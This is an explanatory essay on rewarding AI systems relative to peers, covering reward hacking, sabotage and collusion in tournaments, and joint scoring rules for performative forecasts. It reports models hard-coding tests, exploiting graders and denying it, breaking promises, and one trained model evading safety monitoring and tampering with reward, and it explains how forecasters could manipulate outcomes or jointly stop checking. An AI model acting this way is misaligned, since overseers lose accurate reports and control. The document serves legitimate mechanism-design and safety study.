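# When rewarding AI systems relative to their peers removes harmful incentives

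## What a comparison with peers can and cannot cancel

Relative reward is reward that depends on how a system's score compares with the scores of one or more peers. People have long used it with each other in sales contests, promotion tournaments and exams graded on a curve, which reward people for how they rank and not only for what they produce. Several otherwise different AI safety proposals also use it. Some set two forecasters against each other, some put two debaters before a judge (the person or model whose verdict decides the reward), some train an attacker against a defender, and some rank several answers to the same question. Comparison is attractive because it can remove some of the rewards for bad behaviour that a system would collect if it had no competitors, but it can also leave such rewards in place or add new ones.

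### How reward shapes a trained system

Language models learn first by imitating text and then, in most cases, by reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward may come from a program, such as a set of tests that a piece of code must pass, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because the algorithm has no access to the designer's intent, training makes whatever raised the score more common, including behavior that nobody wanted.

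*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes r*, the true value of an output to the developers, which nobody can compute, from r̃, the proxy that training uses instead. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r*. Less formally, the model gets a high reward by exploiting errors in the measurement of reward instead of doing the intended task. The US standards agency NIST uses the term similarly, for models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". Early in training, a high proxy score usually goes with good work. Strong optimisation then carries the model towards outputs unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, where the score is no longer a reliable guide to quality. Verma mentions a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy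 fell.

The clearest examples come from coding agents, which hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work or attack the tests themselves, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Misunderstanding does not seem to be the cause. The models in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when evaluators asked about them. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often one that framed the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

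How often models do this varies widely with the model and the setting. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages across 25 scenarios built on ordinary agent tasks, reported cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, from the same month, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

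Manipulation is a different fault, in which a system changes the conditions of its task, or the behaviour of the people who act on its output, to score better. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of an inflation forecast, which affects what consumers do and therefore affects inflation. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may then score better by steering the economy towards whatever is easiest to predict. The score in such a case contains no error, but the forecaster obtained it in a harmful way.

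*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that training on a flawed reward can do more than give a model a few bad habits. The researchers took saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewarded finishing the task, while the company's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so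 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's conduct depended heavily on its belief about what earns reward, so choosing a reward for a model like that comes close to choosing its goal.

The misbehaviour can be more serious than a broken promise in a test. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated evaluations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, though the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task.

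### Absolute, relative and rank-based reward

A designer who finds a harmful incentive can try to improve the measure by writing better tests or hiring better judges. Relative reward instead keeps the same measure and compares the system's score with its peers' scores.

Suppose two competing systems score 7 and 5. Under an absolute reward, which depends only on a system's own score, they receive 7 and 5. If each instead receives its own score minus the other's, they get 2 and −2. These rewards always add up to zero, so the contest is zero-sum, and one system's gain is the other's loss. Adding 5 to each reward gives 7 and 3, and the total is now always 10. This makes the contest constant-sum but leaves the incentives unchanged, because adding a fixed amount to a system's reward does not change which action earns the highest reward.

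Rank-based reward depends only on the order of the competitors' scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. If one competitor scores 7 and another scores 5, the first might receive a reward of 1 and the second nothing, and the first would have earned no more by scoring 70. In a larger field, the extreme form is winner-take-all, where the leader receives the whole prize.

A reward can also be relative without being zero-sum. If each competitor receives its own score minus half the rival's, scores of 7 and 5 give rewards of 4.5 and 1.5, and the sum of the rewards depends on the scores. The subtraction argument works fully only when the designer subtracts the rival's entire score.

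### The subtraction

Write each competitor's score as its own contribution, c, plus a common shock, m. A common shock is anything that raises or lowers the scores of all competitors by the same amount: an easier set of questions, a lenient judge, a calmer economy. The first competitor's relative reward is then

(c₁ + m) − (c₂ + m) = c₁ − c₂

and m has gone. If an easier environment adds 3 to both scores, 7 and 5 become 10 and 8, and the difference is still 2. Hudson's formula extends this to any number of competitors: each receives its own score, minus the mean of its rivals' scores, plus a constant. The shock enters once through the competitor's own score and once through the rivals' mean, so it cancels there too.

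The 3 points cancel whether they came from luck or from something one of the competitors did. If they came from luck, the comparison measures the work more fairly, since neither side gets credit for an easy day. If a competitor can make the environment easier, an absolute reward gives it 3 points for doing so, while the difference gives it none. Making the environment harder earns nothing either, so a competitor that cares only about its reward will not manipulate the environment if doing so takes any effort. But the scoring does not penalize manipulation, so it will not deter a system that has some other reason to change the environment.

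Subtracting a peer's score cancels the effect of a change only if the change adds the same amount to both scores. Suppose the scores are 7 and 5, and the easier environment adds 3 to the first and only 1 to the second, making them 10 and 6. The difference grows from 2 to 4, so the first competitor has a motive to bring the change about and the second has a motive to prevent it. Doubling both scores, to 14 and 10, also increases the difference to 4. Rank-based reward does cancel the effect of doubling, because the order stays the same.

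Two other ways of getting ahead survive the subtraction entirely, as the same numbers show.

| What happens | Scores | First competitor's absolute reward | First competitor's relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on both sides | 7 and 5 | 7 | 2 |
| An easier environment adds 3 to both | 10 and 8 | 10 | 2 |
| The first competitor gains 3 by exploiting the judge | 10 and 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The first competitor lowers its rival's score by 3 | 7 and 2 | 7 | 5 |

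Exploiting the judge is worth 3 points under either scheme. If a judge overrates long and confident answers, the competitor that writes them is still rewarded for it, and having a rival does not by itself correct the judge's error.

Rewarding systems relative to their peers creates an incentive, absent under an absolute reward, to sabotage a rival by making its score worse. When the reward is the difference between two scores, lowering the rival's score by a point gains as much as raising one's own by a point, and it may be much easier. Employers who pay people relative to their colleagues have had reason to worry about this. When the reward subtracts the rivals' mean score, the incentive to sabotage any one rival shrinks as the field grows. With four rivals, taking 3 points from one of them gains only 0.75. Under a rank-based reward, sabotage helps only if it changes the order. A competitor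 with a score of 5 gains nothing by lowering its rival's score from 7 to 6, but gets the whole prize by lowering it to 4.

### Equilibrium and self-play

The table changes one competitor's conduct at a time, but in a contest both can act. Suppose that each side can add 3 to its own score by exploiting the judge. If both do, the scores are 10 and 8 and the difference is 2, just as it was when both were honest, so a designer who saw only the rewards would not notice the cheating. A common shock could produce the same scores, but the incentives here are different. Either competitor gains 3 by cheating while the other is honest, and loses 3 by stopping while the other cheats. Cheating on both sides is therefore the equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no competitor gains by changing its own strategy alone. Honesty on both sides is not an equilibrium, even though neither side is better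 off when both cheat.

Exploits can also pass from one system to another. Among Vaid's agents, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. These agents worked as teammates, not rivals.

In Hudson's definition of equilibrium, each agent chooses its report while the reports of all the others are held fixed. Subtracting its rivals' scores therefore subtracts a constant, and the agent still has an incentive to score well itself. Such results describe states in which no agent has a reason to change its report. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular training run reaches such a state and, if there are several, which one.

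Many of those experiments use self-play, training in which one model plays both sides of a game. The opponent improves as the model improves, so the designer doesn't need to find other opponents. But the algorithm must credit each side with only its own reward while holding the other side's play fixed. In a zero-sum game the two rewards always add up to zero, so a model credited with both would have nothing to improve. The average reward can't be used to measure progress either, because it stays at zero whether the two sides are getting better at the task or better at fooling the judge.

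### What to ask of a contest

Four questions, then, decide what a comparison does to a given incentive.

Whether a manipulation moves all scores equally often depends more on details of the set-up than on the kind of misconduct. Suppose two coding agents must pass the same tests. If they share one copy of the test file, an agent that weakens the tests raises both scores and gains no advantage over its rival. If each agent has its own copy, the same tampering raises only the tamperer's score, so it keeps the full benefit.

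When a manipulation favours one side, much depends on whether the rival can expose or punish it. A relative reward gives the rival a motive to do so. If the second competitor shows that the first one's 10 should have been a 7, its own reward rises from −5 to −2. But motive is not enough when the rival cannot detect the fault, when the judge cannot follow the explanation, or when checking takes too much effort. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models this last problem with one system that answers and an auditor that may check the answer. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer and loses some reward for each audit and each false alarm. Suppose that a catch adds 10, an audit subtracts 1 and the auditor makes no mistakes. The auditor then gains from checking only if more than one answer in ten is bad. Rewards in this model affect the principal (the person who asks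 for predictions or work and decides what to do with them) only through the behaviour they induce in the two systems, so a reward for catching faults does not protect the principal if it induces no checking.

It also matters whether competitors can sabotage each other. They have few ways to do so if they work separately and submit sealed entries, but many if they share tools, files or an office. They also have many if their task is to attack each other's work, in which case the designer has to distinguish fair criticism from unfair criticism.

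Two competitors in a zero-sum contest cannot both raise their rewards by cooperating, because the sum is fixed. They can both gain only from something the reward leaves out. Effort is the obvious candidate, since both may prefer doing less work to a hard struggle that ends at the same difference of 2. With three or more competitors, two can also gain together at the expense of a third. Hudson therefore uses a stricter notion alongside ordinary equilibrium, the strong equilibrium, in which no group can change its strategies together so that some member gains and none loses. Collusion is coordination between competitors for a benefit that the contest was meant to deny them. The principal would welcome an agreement to stop fooling the judge, but an agreement to stop checking each other's answers would save just as much effort, and it might be impossible to distinguish the two from the scores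 alone.

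## Workers paid relative to their colleagues

A firm that promotes one of two managers, or gives a bonus to the month's top salesperson, runs a contest of the kind just described. Economists worked out much of the theory of such contests in the early 1980s and have since tested it on farms and in laboratories. People dislike risk, get tired and make friends with their rivals, all of which affects how they respond to being compared.

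### The tournament model

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked how hard two workers will try when a firm pays a prize W₁ to whoever produces more and a smaller prize W₂ to the other. Each worker's output is

q = μ + ε

where μ is the average output the worker chooses to aim for and ε is luck. Aiming higher costs the worker C(μ), and each further unit costs more than the last. Luck averages zero, has a standard deviation of σ, and is independent between the two workers. In the original paper μ stands for skill that a worker acquires over a career, but the same equations describe effort on a single job.

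The first worker wins if μ₁ + ε₁ is greater than μ₂ + ε₂, which happens when the lead in effort, μ₁ − μ₂, exceeds the difference in luck, ε₂ − ε₁. Call the probability of this P. The first worker's expected payoff is then

W₂ + P(W₁ − W₂) − C(μ₁)

One more unit of effort raises P by g(μ₁ − μ₂), where g is the probability density of the difference in luck. The worker keeps adding effort until the gain from one more unit, the prize gap times g, no longer exceeds its cost. Two identical workers choose the same effort, so μ₁ − μ₂ is zero, and in equilibrium

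C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0)

The left side is the cost of the last unit of effort. On the right, g(0) measures how often the contest is so close that a little more effort would decide it. If each worker's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) equals 1/(2σ√π), so effort rises with the prize gap and falls as luck varies more.

Suppose the workers pack boxes and the standard deviation of each worker's luck is 10 boxes. Packing one more box then raises a worker's chance of winning by about 2.82 percentage points. With a prize gap of $100, that is worth $2.82, so each worker adds boxes until the effort of packing another outweighs $2.82. Doubling the gap raises this figure to $5.64, and doubling the noise lowers it to $1.41. Only the gap between the prizes affects effort, so prizes of $200 and $100 induce as much effort as prizes of $1,100 and $1,000, though the level of the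 prizes does affect who is willing to enter.

A firm can therefore choose the gap to get the effort it wants. If a box is worth $5 to the firm, a gap of about $177 makes each worker keep going until another box would take more than $5 worth of effort. A piece rate (a fixed payment per unit produced) of $5 a box would make them stop at the same point. Lazear and Rosen concluded that the two schemes are equally efficient for workers indifferent to risk. They used the model to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. The president's salary is a prize, and much of its effect is to motivate the people still competing for it.

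This equilibrium exists only if luck has enough influence on who wins. If it had very little, slightly more effort would almost guarantee a win, and each worker would try to outdo the other until the prize was no longer worth the effort. One of them would then do better to give up, and the other could work less.

Differences in ability cause another problem. Lazear and Rosen showed that when workers know their own ability and firms do not, the less able prefer to enter the contests designed for the more able, where the prizes are better. In the resulting mixed contests, one type works too hard and the other too little, unless the two types are equally common. Firms can select entrants by their past record or, if everyone's ability is known, handicap the stronger competitors.

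### What a colleague's output reveals

A piece rate would produce the same effort, so nothing so far gives a firm a reason to prefer a contest. But Holmström (1982) argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that competition among workers "has merit solely as a device to extract information" and that "competition per se is worthless".

A firm cannot observe effort, so when a worker produces little, it cannot tell whether the worker slacked or had a bad week. If a colleague in the same conditions also produced little, a bad week becomes the likelier explanation. The worker's pay should therefore depend partly on the colleague's output, even though the worker has no influence over it. But if the two sell unrelated products in different countries, the firm learns nothing about the worker's effort from the colleague's output, and tying pay to it would only expose the worker to the colleague's luck.

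A short calculation shows how much of the colleague's output to subtract. Add a common shock, m, with a standard deviation of s, to both workers' outputs, and let the first worker's pay depend on

q₁ − b q₂

where b is a fraction between 0 and 1. One more box of the worker's own output earns the same whatever b is, so b does not change the incentive to work. It changes the risk, because the variance of this measure is

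(1 − b)²s² + (1 + b²)σ²

The first term is what remains of the common shock, and the second is both workers' personal luck. The total is smallest when b = s²/(s² + σ²). In the following figures, σ stays at 10.

| Standard deviation of the common shock | Variance with no comparison | Variance with full subtraction | Best fraction to subtract | Variance at that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
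| 10 | 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.9 | 190 |

When there is no common shock, the comparison doubles the variance without any benefit. The firm pays for this, because workers who dislike risk want higher average pay to accept more of it. When the common shock is large, the comparison removes most of the risk. Lazear and Rosen's example of a common shock is a supervisor whose bias affects all workers' assessments similarly.

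Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved a version of this for contests that pay by rank. In their model, a risk-neutral firm employs many risk-averse workers. The best individual contracts outperform the best tournament if there is no common shock, but the tournament does better if the common shock varies widely enough.

The first half of that result seems to conflict with Lazear and Rosen, who found examples without any common shock in which risk-averse workers prefer the tournament. But the two papers compare tournaments with different alternatives. Lazear and Rosen used a piece rate that rises linearly with output, which exposes workers to very good and very bad luck. The tournament helped workers in their examples by limiting pay to two possible amounts. A firm can provide the same protection without competition by paying a higher wage to anyone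 who beats a fixed standard, which also reduces the relevant variance from 2σ² to σ².

Lazear and Rosen saw another advantage in contests, because ranking people can be cheaper than measuring each person's output. They thought this was why firms pay salespeople by output but make executives compete.

Holmström's condition also weakens the case for subtracting a rival's whole score. Full subtraction removes every reward for deliberately causing a common shock, but it also adds noise where personal luck matters. In the middle row of the table, a firm that wanted only to reduce risk would subtract half the colleague's output. The scheme would then no longer be zero-sum, and a worker who could raise everyone's output by 3 boxes at the firm's expense would keep credit for 1.5 of them. Comparing each worker with the average of many colleagues makes full subtraction less noisy, because the colleagues'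 personal luck averages out. With 100 colleagues, the variance is 101 instead of 200.

An experiment in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) fits the view that competition does not itself motivate workers more than other financial incentives do. Offering a tournament prize raised working time and effort by more than 80% compared with no explicit financial incentive, but effort was similar under a piece rate or a tournament with a low prize. Men worked longer than women only in the high-prize tournament.

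### Sabotage

Workers in the tournament model can affect only their own output. Suppose instead that one of them can also reduce the rival's output by k boxes, at a personal cost of D(k) in trouble and risk of discovery. Since a box fewer for the rival counts for as much as a box more of one's own, the worker sabotages until

D′(k) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0)

The right side is the same as in the condition for effort, so a firm that widens the prize gap to get more work also raises the return to sabotage. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) concluded that where rewards depend on comparisons, narrowing pay differences among the workers being compared reduces uncooperative behaviour. Some narrowing is efficient even though it weakens the incentive to work.

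*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which both effort and sabotage were higher when the gap between the prizes was wider, as the two conditions predict.

Office workers can sabotage a colleague by reviewing the colleague's work dishonestly, and they seldom destroy anything. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010) examined this kind of sabotage in an experiment. The design and figures given here come from the 2007 working paper. The researchers had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend half an hour preparing letters and addressing the envelopes by hand. Each student then counted the envelopes in each of the other students' boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier,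 who had no stake in the outcome, to count and rate everything.

Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the plain tournament, pay depended on the supervisor's assessment, and the most productive student in each group received a $25 bonus. In the tournament with sabotage, pay and the bonus depended on the average assessment by the supervisor and the other students, so every student could gain by giving the others low assessments.

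| Average per student | Envelopes produced | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament with sabotage | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output by about one envelope, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.06). Once peer review counted, output fell below the piece-rate level. Students then credited each other with two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did, though under the piece rate they had credited slightly too many. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Students undercounted rivals most when those rivals had produced more than they had, on average reporting a lead of four envelopes as three.

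The fall in output is the more important result, because it came from students making fewer and worse envelopes, not from anyone destroying them. In the tournament with sabotage, only 60% of students expected an accurate count, against 88% across the whole experiment. Once the researchers controlled for this expectation, the fall attributed to the scheme disappeared. They inferred that people work less when they expect others to misreport their work. This is plausible but uncertain, because the students reported their expectations at the end of the session, after they had done their own counting.

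Students marked each other down by about one envelope even in the plain tournament, where their assessments had no effect on anyone's pay. The incentive model doesn't predict this. Carpenter and colleagues suggest it was an emotional response to competition, although the evidence for this gap is also weak (p = 0.09). They also cite two earlier studies outside the laboratory. In one, soccer teams with more to gain from winning put more effort into both attack and dirty play, but scored no more goals overall. In the other, a survey of Australian manufacturing, workers helped each other less where the incentives for promotion were strong.

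*Sabotage in contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of theory and evidence, likewise reports that contestants aim most sabotage at the ablest among them. A contest meant to identify the best worker therefore gives rivals the most reason to sabotage that worker. The survey also reports that the mere possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort.

Some remedies reduce sabotage without changing the prizes. Harbring and Irlenbusch found that people did less damage when the instructions openly called it "sabotage". Vandegrift and Yavas found in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (2010) that people who faced the same opponent repeatedly chose sabotage less often than people who kept meeting new ones. But the people with repeated opponents also performed worse, because the less able participants did poorly. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, communication helped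 when the workers and their employer agreed on flatter prizes and higher output, which means giving up part of the contest.

### Gambling from behind

Lazear and Rosen also assumed that workers cannot choose how much luck affects their output. When workers can choose this, rewarding them by rank gives those who are behind a reason to take more risk.

Suppose one worker expects to finish 10 boxes behind the other, and the standard deviation of each worker's luck is again 10 boxes. The trailing worker has a 24% chance of winning. Switching to an erratic method with a standard deviation of 30 boxes raises that chance to 38% without changing average output. Even if the erratic method reduces average output by 5 boxes, the chance of winning is still 32%, so the worker gains by choosing a method that is worse for the firm. The leader has the opposite incentive, because eliminating all luck from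 their own work would raise their chance of winning from 76% to 84%, and they would accept some loss of output to do it.

The ranking creates this incentive. If pay depended on the difference between the two outputs, the erratic method would lower the trailing worker's expected result from −10 to −15, and a worker indifferent to risk would avoid it. In a large field with a single prize, even a contestant of average ability needs an unusual result to win. Entrants in forecasting contests are tempted to exaggerate for the same reason.

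In the envelope experiment, the tenth of students who scored highest on a risk-taking questionnaire produced about as many envelopes as the others, but of lower quality. This weakly suggests that taste for risk affects the quality of work, but it is a difference between personalities and does not show that falling behind makes people take more risks.

### The fruit pickers who held back

Lazear and Rosen's contestants do not communicate or collude, but workers who spend all day in the same field can do both. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) studied a British fruit farm that switched from relative pay to piece rates partway through a picking season. Under the relative scheme, each picker's hourly pay was a fixed wage multiplied by the picker's speed and divided by the average speed in the field.

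If the wage is £5 an hour and 40 pickers each pick 6 kilos an hour, all of them earn £5. When one speeds up to 7 kilos, the average rises slightly, that picker's pay rises by 81p, and each of the other 39 loses about 2p. Those losses also add up to 81p, because the scheme is constant-sum in money: total pay is always 40 times £5.

Under relative pay, a picker who cared only about money and effort would ignore the other pickers' losses, and so would have almost as much reason to work hard as under a piece rate that paid the same per kilo, here 83p. But the economists found that the average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates. They concluded that pickers on relative pay had partly taken into account the harm their speed did to others, especially when they worked alongside friends.

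The pickers could all gain by slowing down because picking faster was more tiring, and their pay didn't account for that. If all 40 slow from 6 kilos an hour to 4, each still earns £5 and goes home less tired, while the farm gets a third less fruit.

Such restraint is fragile, because a picker gains more by breaking it as the group slows down. An extra kilo earns a picker 81p when everyone picks 6 kilos and £1.21 when everyone picks 4. The pickers therefore needed some way to notice and discourage anyone who sped up, and the farm's crops provided a test of this. Some of the fruit grew on low plants, where pickers could see each other, and some on tall, dense shrubs that hid them. The pickers held back only where they could see one another. Concern for friends alone cannot explain this, since it would have slowed them down behind the shrubs too.

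A weakness of comparing productivity before and after a single change of pay scheme is that the weather, the crop or the pickers' experience might have changed at the same time. These changes could explain some of a general rise in productivity, but they are much less able to explain why the rise depended on who worked beside whom and on whether they could see each other.

Friendship at work also affects productivity when workers have no reason to collude. In *Social Incentives in the Workplace* (2009), the same three economists studied workers whose effort did not affect each other's pay. These workers were more productive beside abler friends and less productive beside less able ones. Ashraf and Bandiera (2018), reviewing research on social incentives in organisations, add that pay schemes that create inequality among peers may discourage the least productive workers and slow them further.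 A firm that drops relative pay removes the pickers' reason to protect each other's wages, but their friendships will still affect how fast they work.

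## Two predictors scored against each other

People may act on a forecast before anyone can check it, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may use its forecasts to influence events, as with the inflation forecast described earlier. Scoring two forecasters against each other can remove this incentive if both know the same things and can influence events only through their forecasts.

### How accuracy rewards steering

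A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that an honest report gets the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The log score, for example, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Both scores are at most zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

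An honest forecaster scores better on some questions than on others. If an event has a 50% chance, the expected log score of an honest forecast is −0.693, and if it has a 90% chance, −0.325. Every strictly proper scoring rule favours lopsided odds in this way. This is harmless when the forecaster has no influence on the odds, but some predictions, usually called performative predictions, change the outcome they are about.

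Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% plus half of the forecast probability. The only honest forecast is then 60%, because 30% plus half of 60% is 60%, and its expected Brier score is −0.24. If the AI instead forecasts a run with certainty, the chance of a run rises to 80% and the expected score improves to −0.20. No other forecast scores better, so an AI that maximises its score will exaggerate the danger and make a run more likely. If the chance starts from 20% instead of 30%, the honest forecast is 40% and the best-scoring one is zero. A forecast of zero calms depositors but understates the risk, which is 20%.

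Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. When there are only two possible outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but only by making accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated worlds, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

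Honest forecasting would not fully solve the problem either. In the researchers' version of the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be correct. The Brier score for a correct forecast is −0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an AI rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank open.

Language models first learn to predict existing text, which their predictions cannot change. Hudson describes several ways a model might still learn to influence the outcomes it predicts. It might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models that score best, including any that do so by influencing outcomes. Or a model trained on historical data might continue to pursue accuracy when people act on its predictions. In the worst case, a capable predictor would push the world towards a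 catastrophe that kills people, because that would make the future easier to predict.

### Predictions for each action

A forecast affects the world through people's responses to it, so an obvious remedy is to ask what would happen under each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) illustrate this with Covid-19 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecaster says a large outbreak is more likely than not, and distancing always prevents one. Then no single forecast can be correct, because a warning prevents the outbreak and reassurance allows it. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and neither prediction becomes false when policymakers act on it.

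Conditional predictions create a new problem because the principal takes only one action and can check only the prediction about that action. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm showed how a predictor can exploit this. In their example, which Hudson repeats, the good outcome has a probability of 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2, and the principal will choose whichever action the predictor rates higher.

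If the predictor is honest, the principal chooses action 1 and the expected log score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693

Suppose the predictor instead rates action 1 at 0.2 and stays honest about action 2. The principal now chooses action 2, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

The predictor gains 0.131 and the principal's chance of a good outcome falls by half. Nobody will discover the false statement, because it concerns an action the principal did not take, and the one prediction the principal can check is perfectly accurate.

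Hudson's hospital example shows how much this could matter. Suppose patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. A predictor does best by reporting 90% for ordinary care and something higher for extra care. The hospital then withholds the extra care, and the predictor scores −0.325 for a confident and correct forecast of death, instead of the −0.500 it would have received for an honest forecast about patients given extra care.

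Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this for a single predictor if the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal can use it without first assigning each one a value. Boeken and colleagues extended the impossibility result to a much wider range of ways forecasts can influence decisions.

One solution is to choose actions at random. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a single predictor will be honest about every action if the principal might choose any of them and divides the predictor's score by the probability of the action chosen. A lie about any action might then be exposed, and dividing the score compensates for how rarely that happens. But the principal must know the exact probabilities and be willing to take terrible actions occasionally. If it takes an action once in a million decisions,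 the score for that action must be multiplied by a million, and a model would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from it.

### The joint scoring rule

Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors, A and B, for a full set of conditional predictions, and to reward each relative to the other. If s is a strictly proper scoring rule and the principal takes action a, A receives

s(A's prediction for a) − s(B's prediction for a)

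and B receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

The Brier score makes it easy to see what the subtraction does. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

−(f − q)² − q(1 − q)

The term (f − q)² is the forecaster's own error. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is a common shock because it is the same for both predictors. Moving the principal from action 1 to action 2 shrinks this second term from 0.25 to 0.1875. A predictor scored alone would benefit from that reduction, but when two predictors are scored against each other, the term cancels and only the difference between their errors remains.

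The principal also needs a rule for choosing an action when the predictors disagree. Under the rule Hudson first called "optimistic", the principal believes the more favourable of the two predictions about each action, then takes the action that looks best. The table shows this rule applied to Othman and Sandholm's example. Each pair of numbers gives the reported chances of a good outcome under action 1 and action 2.

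| A reports | B reports | Principal takes | A's own log score | A's relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Action 1 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Action 1 | −0.916 | −0.223 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | Action 2 | −0.815 | −0.253 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | Action 2 | −0.562 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | Action 1 | −0.693 | 0.223 |

A now loses 0.223 by telling the lie that gained a single predictor 0.131. B's honest report keeps action 1 ranked first, so the principal takes it and finds out that A was wrong. A can change the decision by exaggerating the merits of action 2, but the principal then takes action 2 and tests the exaggerated prediction.

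If both predictors understate action 1, as in the fourth row, neither loses anything. But either could then gain 0.223 by telling the truth, so this is not an equilibrium. The gain depends on the principal being optimistic. A pessimistic principal, who believed the less favourable prediction about each action, would still rate action 1 at 0.2 after A had corrected its prediction. The principal would keep taking action 2, A would gain nothing, and both predictors could go on understating action 1.

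### Why the principal gets the best action

Hudson's main theorem covers any number of actions and outcomes. It assumes that the predictors all know the true probabilities, that each cares only about its own reward, and that the principal follows the optimistic rule. Under these assumptions, in every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and every predictor reports honestly about that action. The argument is easiest to follow with two predictors.

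In equilibrium, neither predictor has a negative expected reward, because it could get zero by copying the other's entire report. The two rewards add up to zero, so neither expected reward can be positive either. So if a predictor could raise its expected reward above zero by changing its report, the two predictors are not in equilibrium.

Suppose one predictor's report makes an action look better than the best action really is. The principal will then choose an action because of an exaggerated prediction. Say A made it. B can tell the truth about that action without changing the choice, because the principal is already relying on A's more favourable figure. B's prediction is then accurate and A's is not, so B earns more than zero. Exaggeration of this kind therefore cannot occur in equilibrium.

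Now suppose A makes the best action look worse than it is. If B predicts its outcome accurately, no other action looks better, so the principal takes it. B then earns more than zero because its prediction was accurate and A's was not, so this cannot be an equilibrium either.

In the remaining case, both predictors describe the best action correctly and neither makes any other action look better, so the principal takes the best action. Complete honesty is always one such equilibrium.

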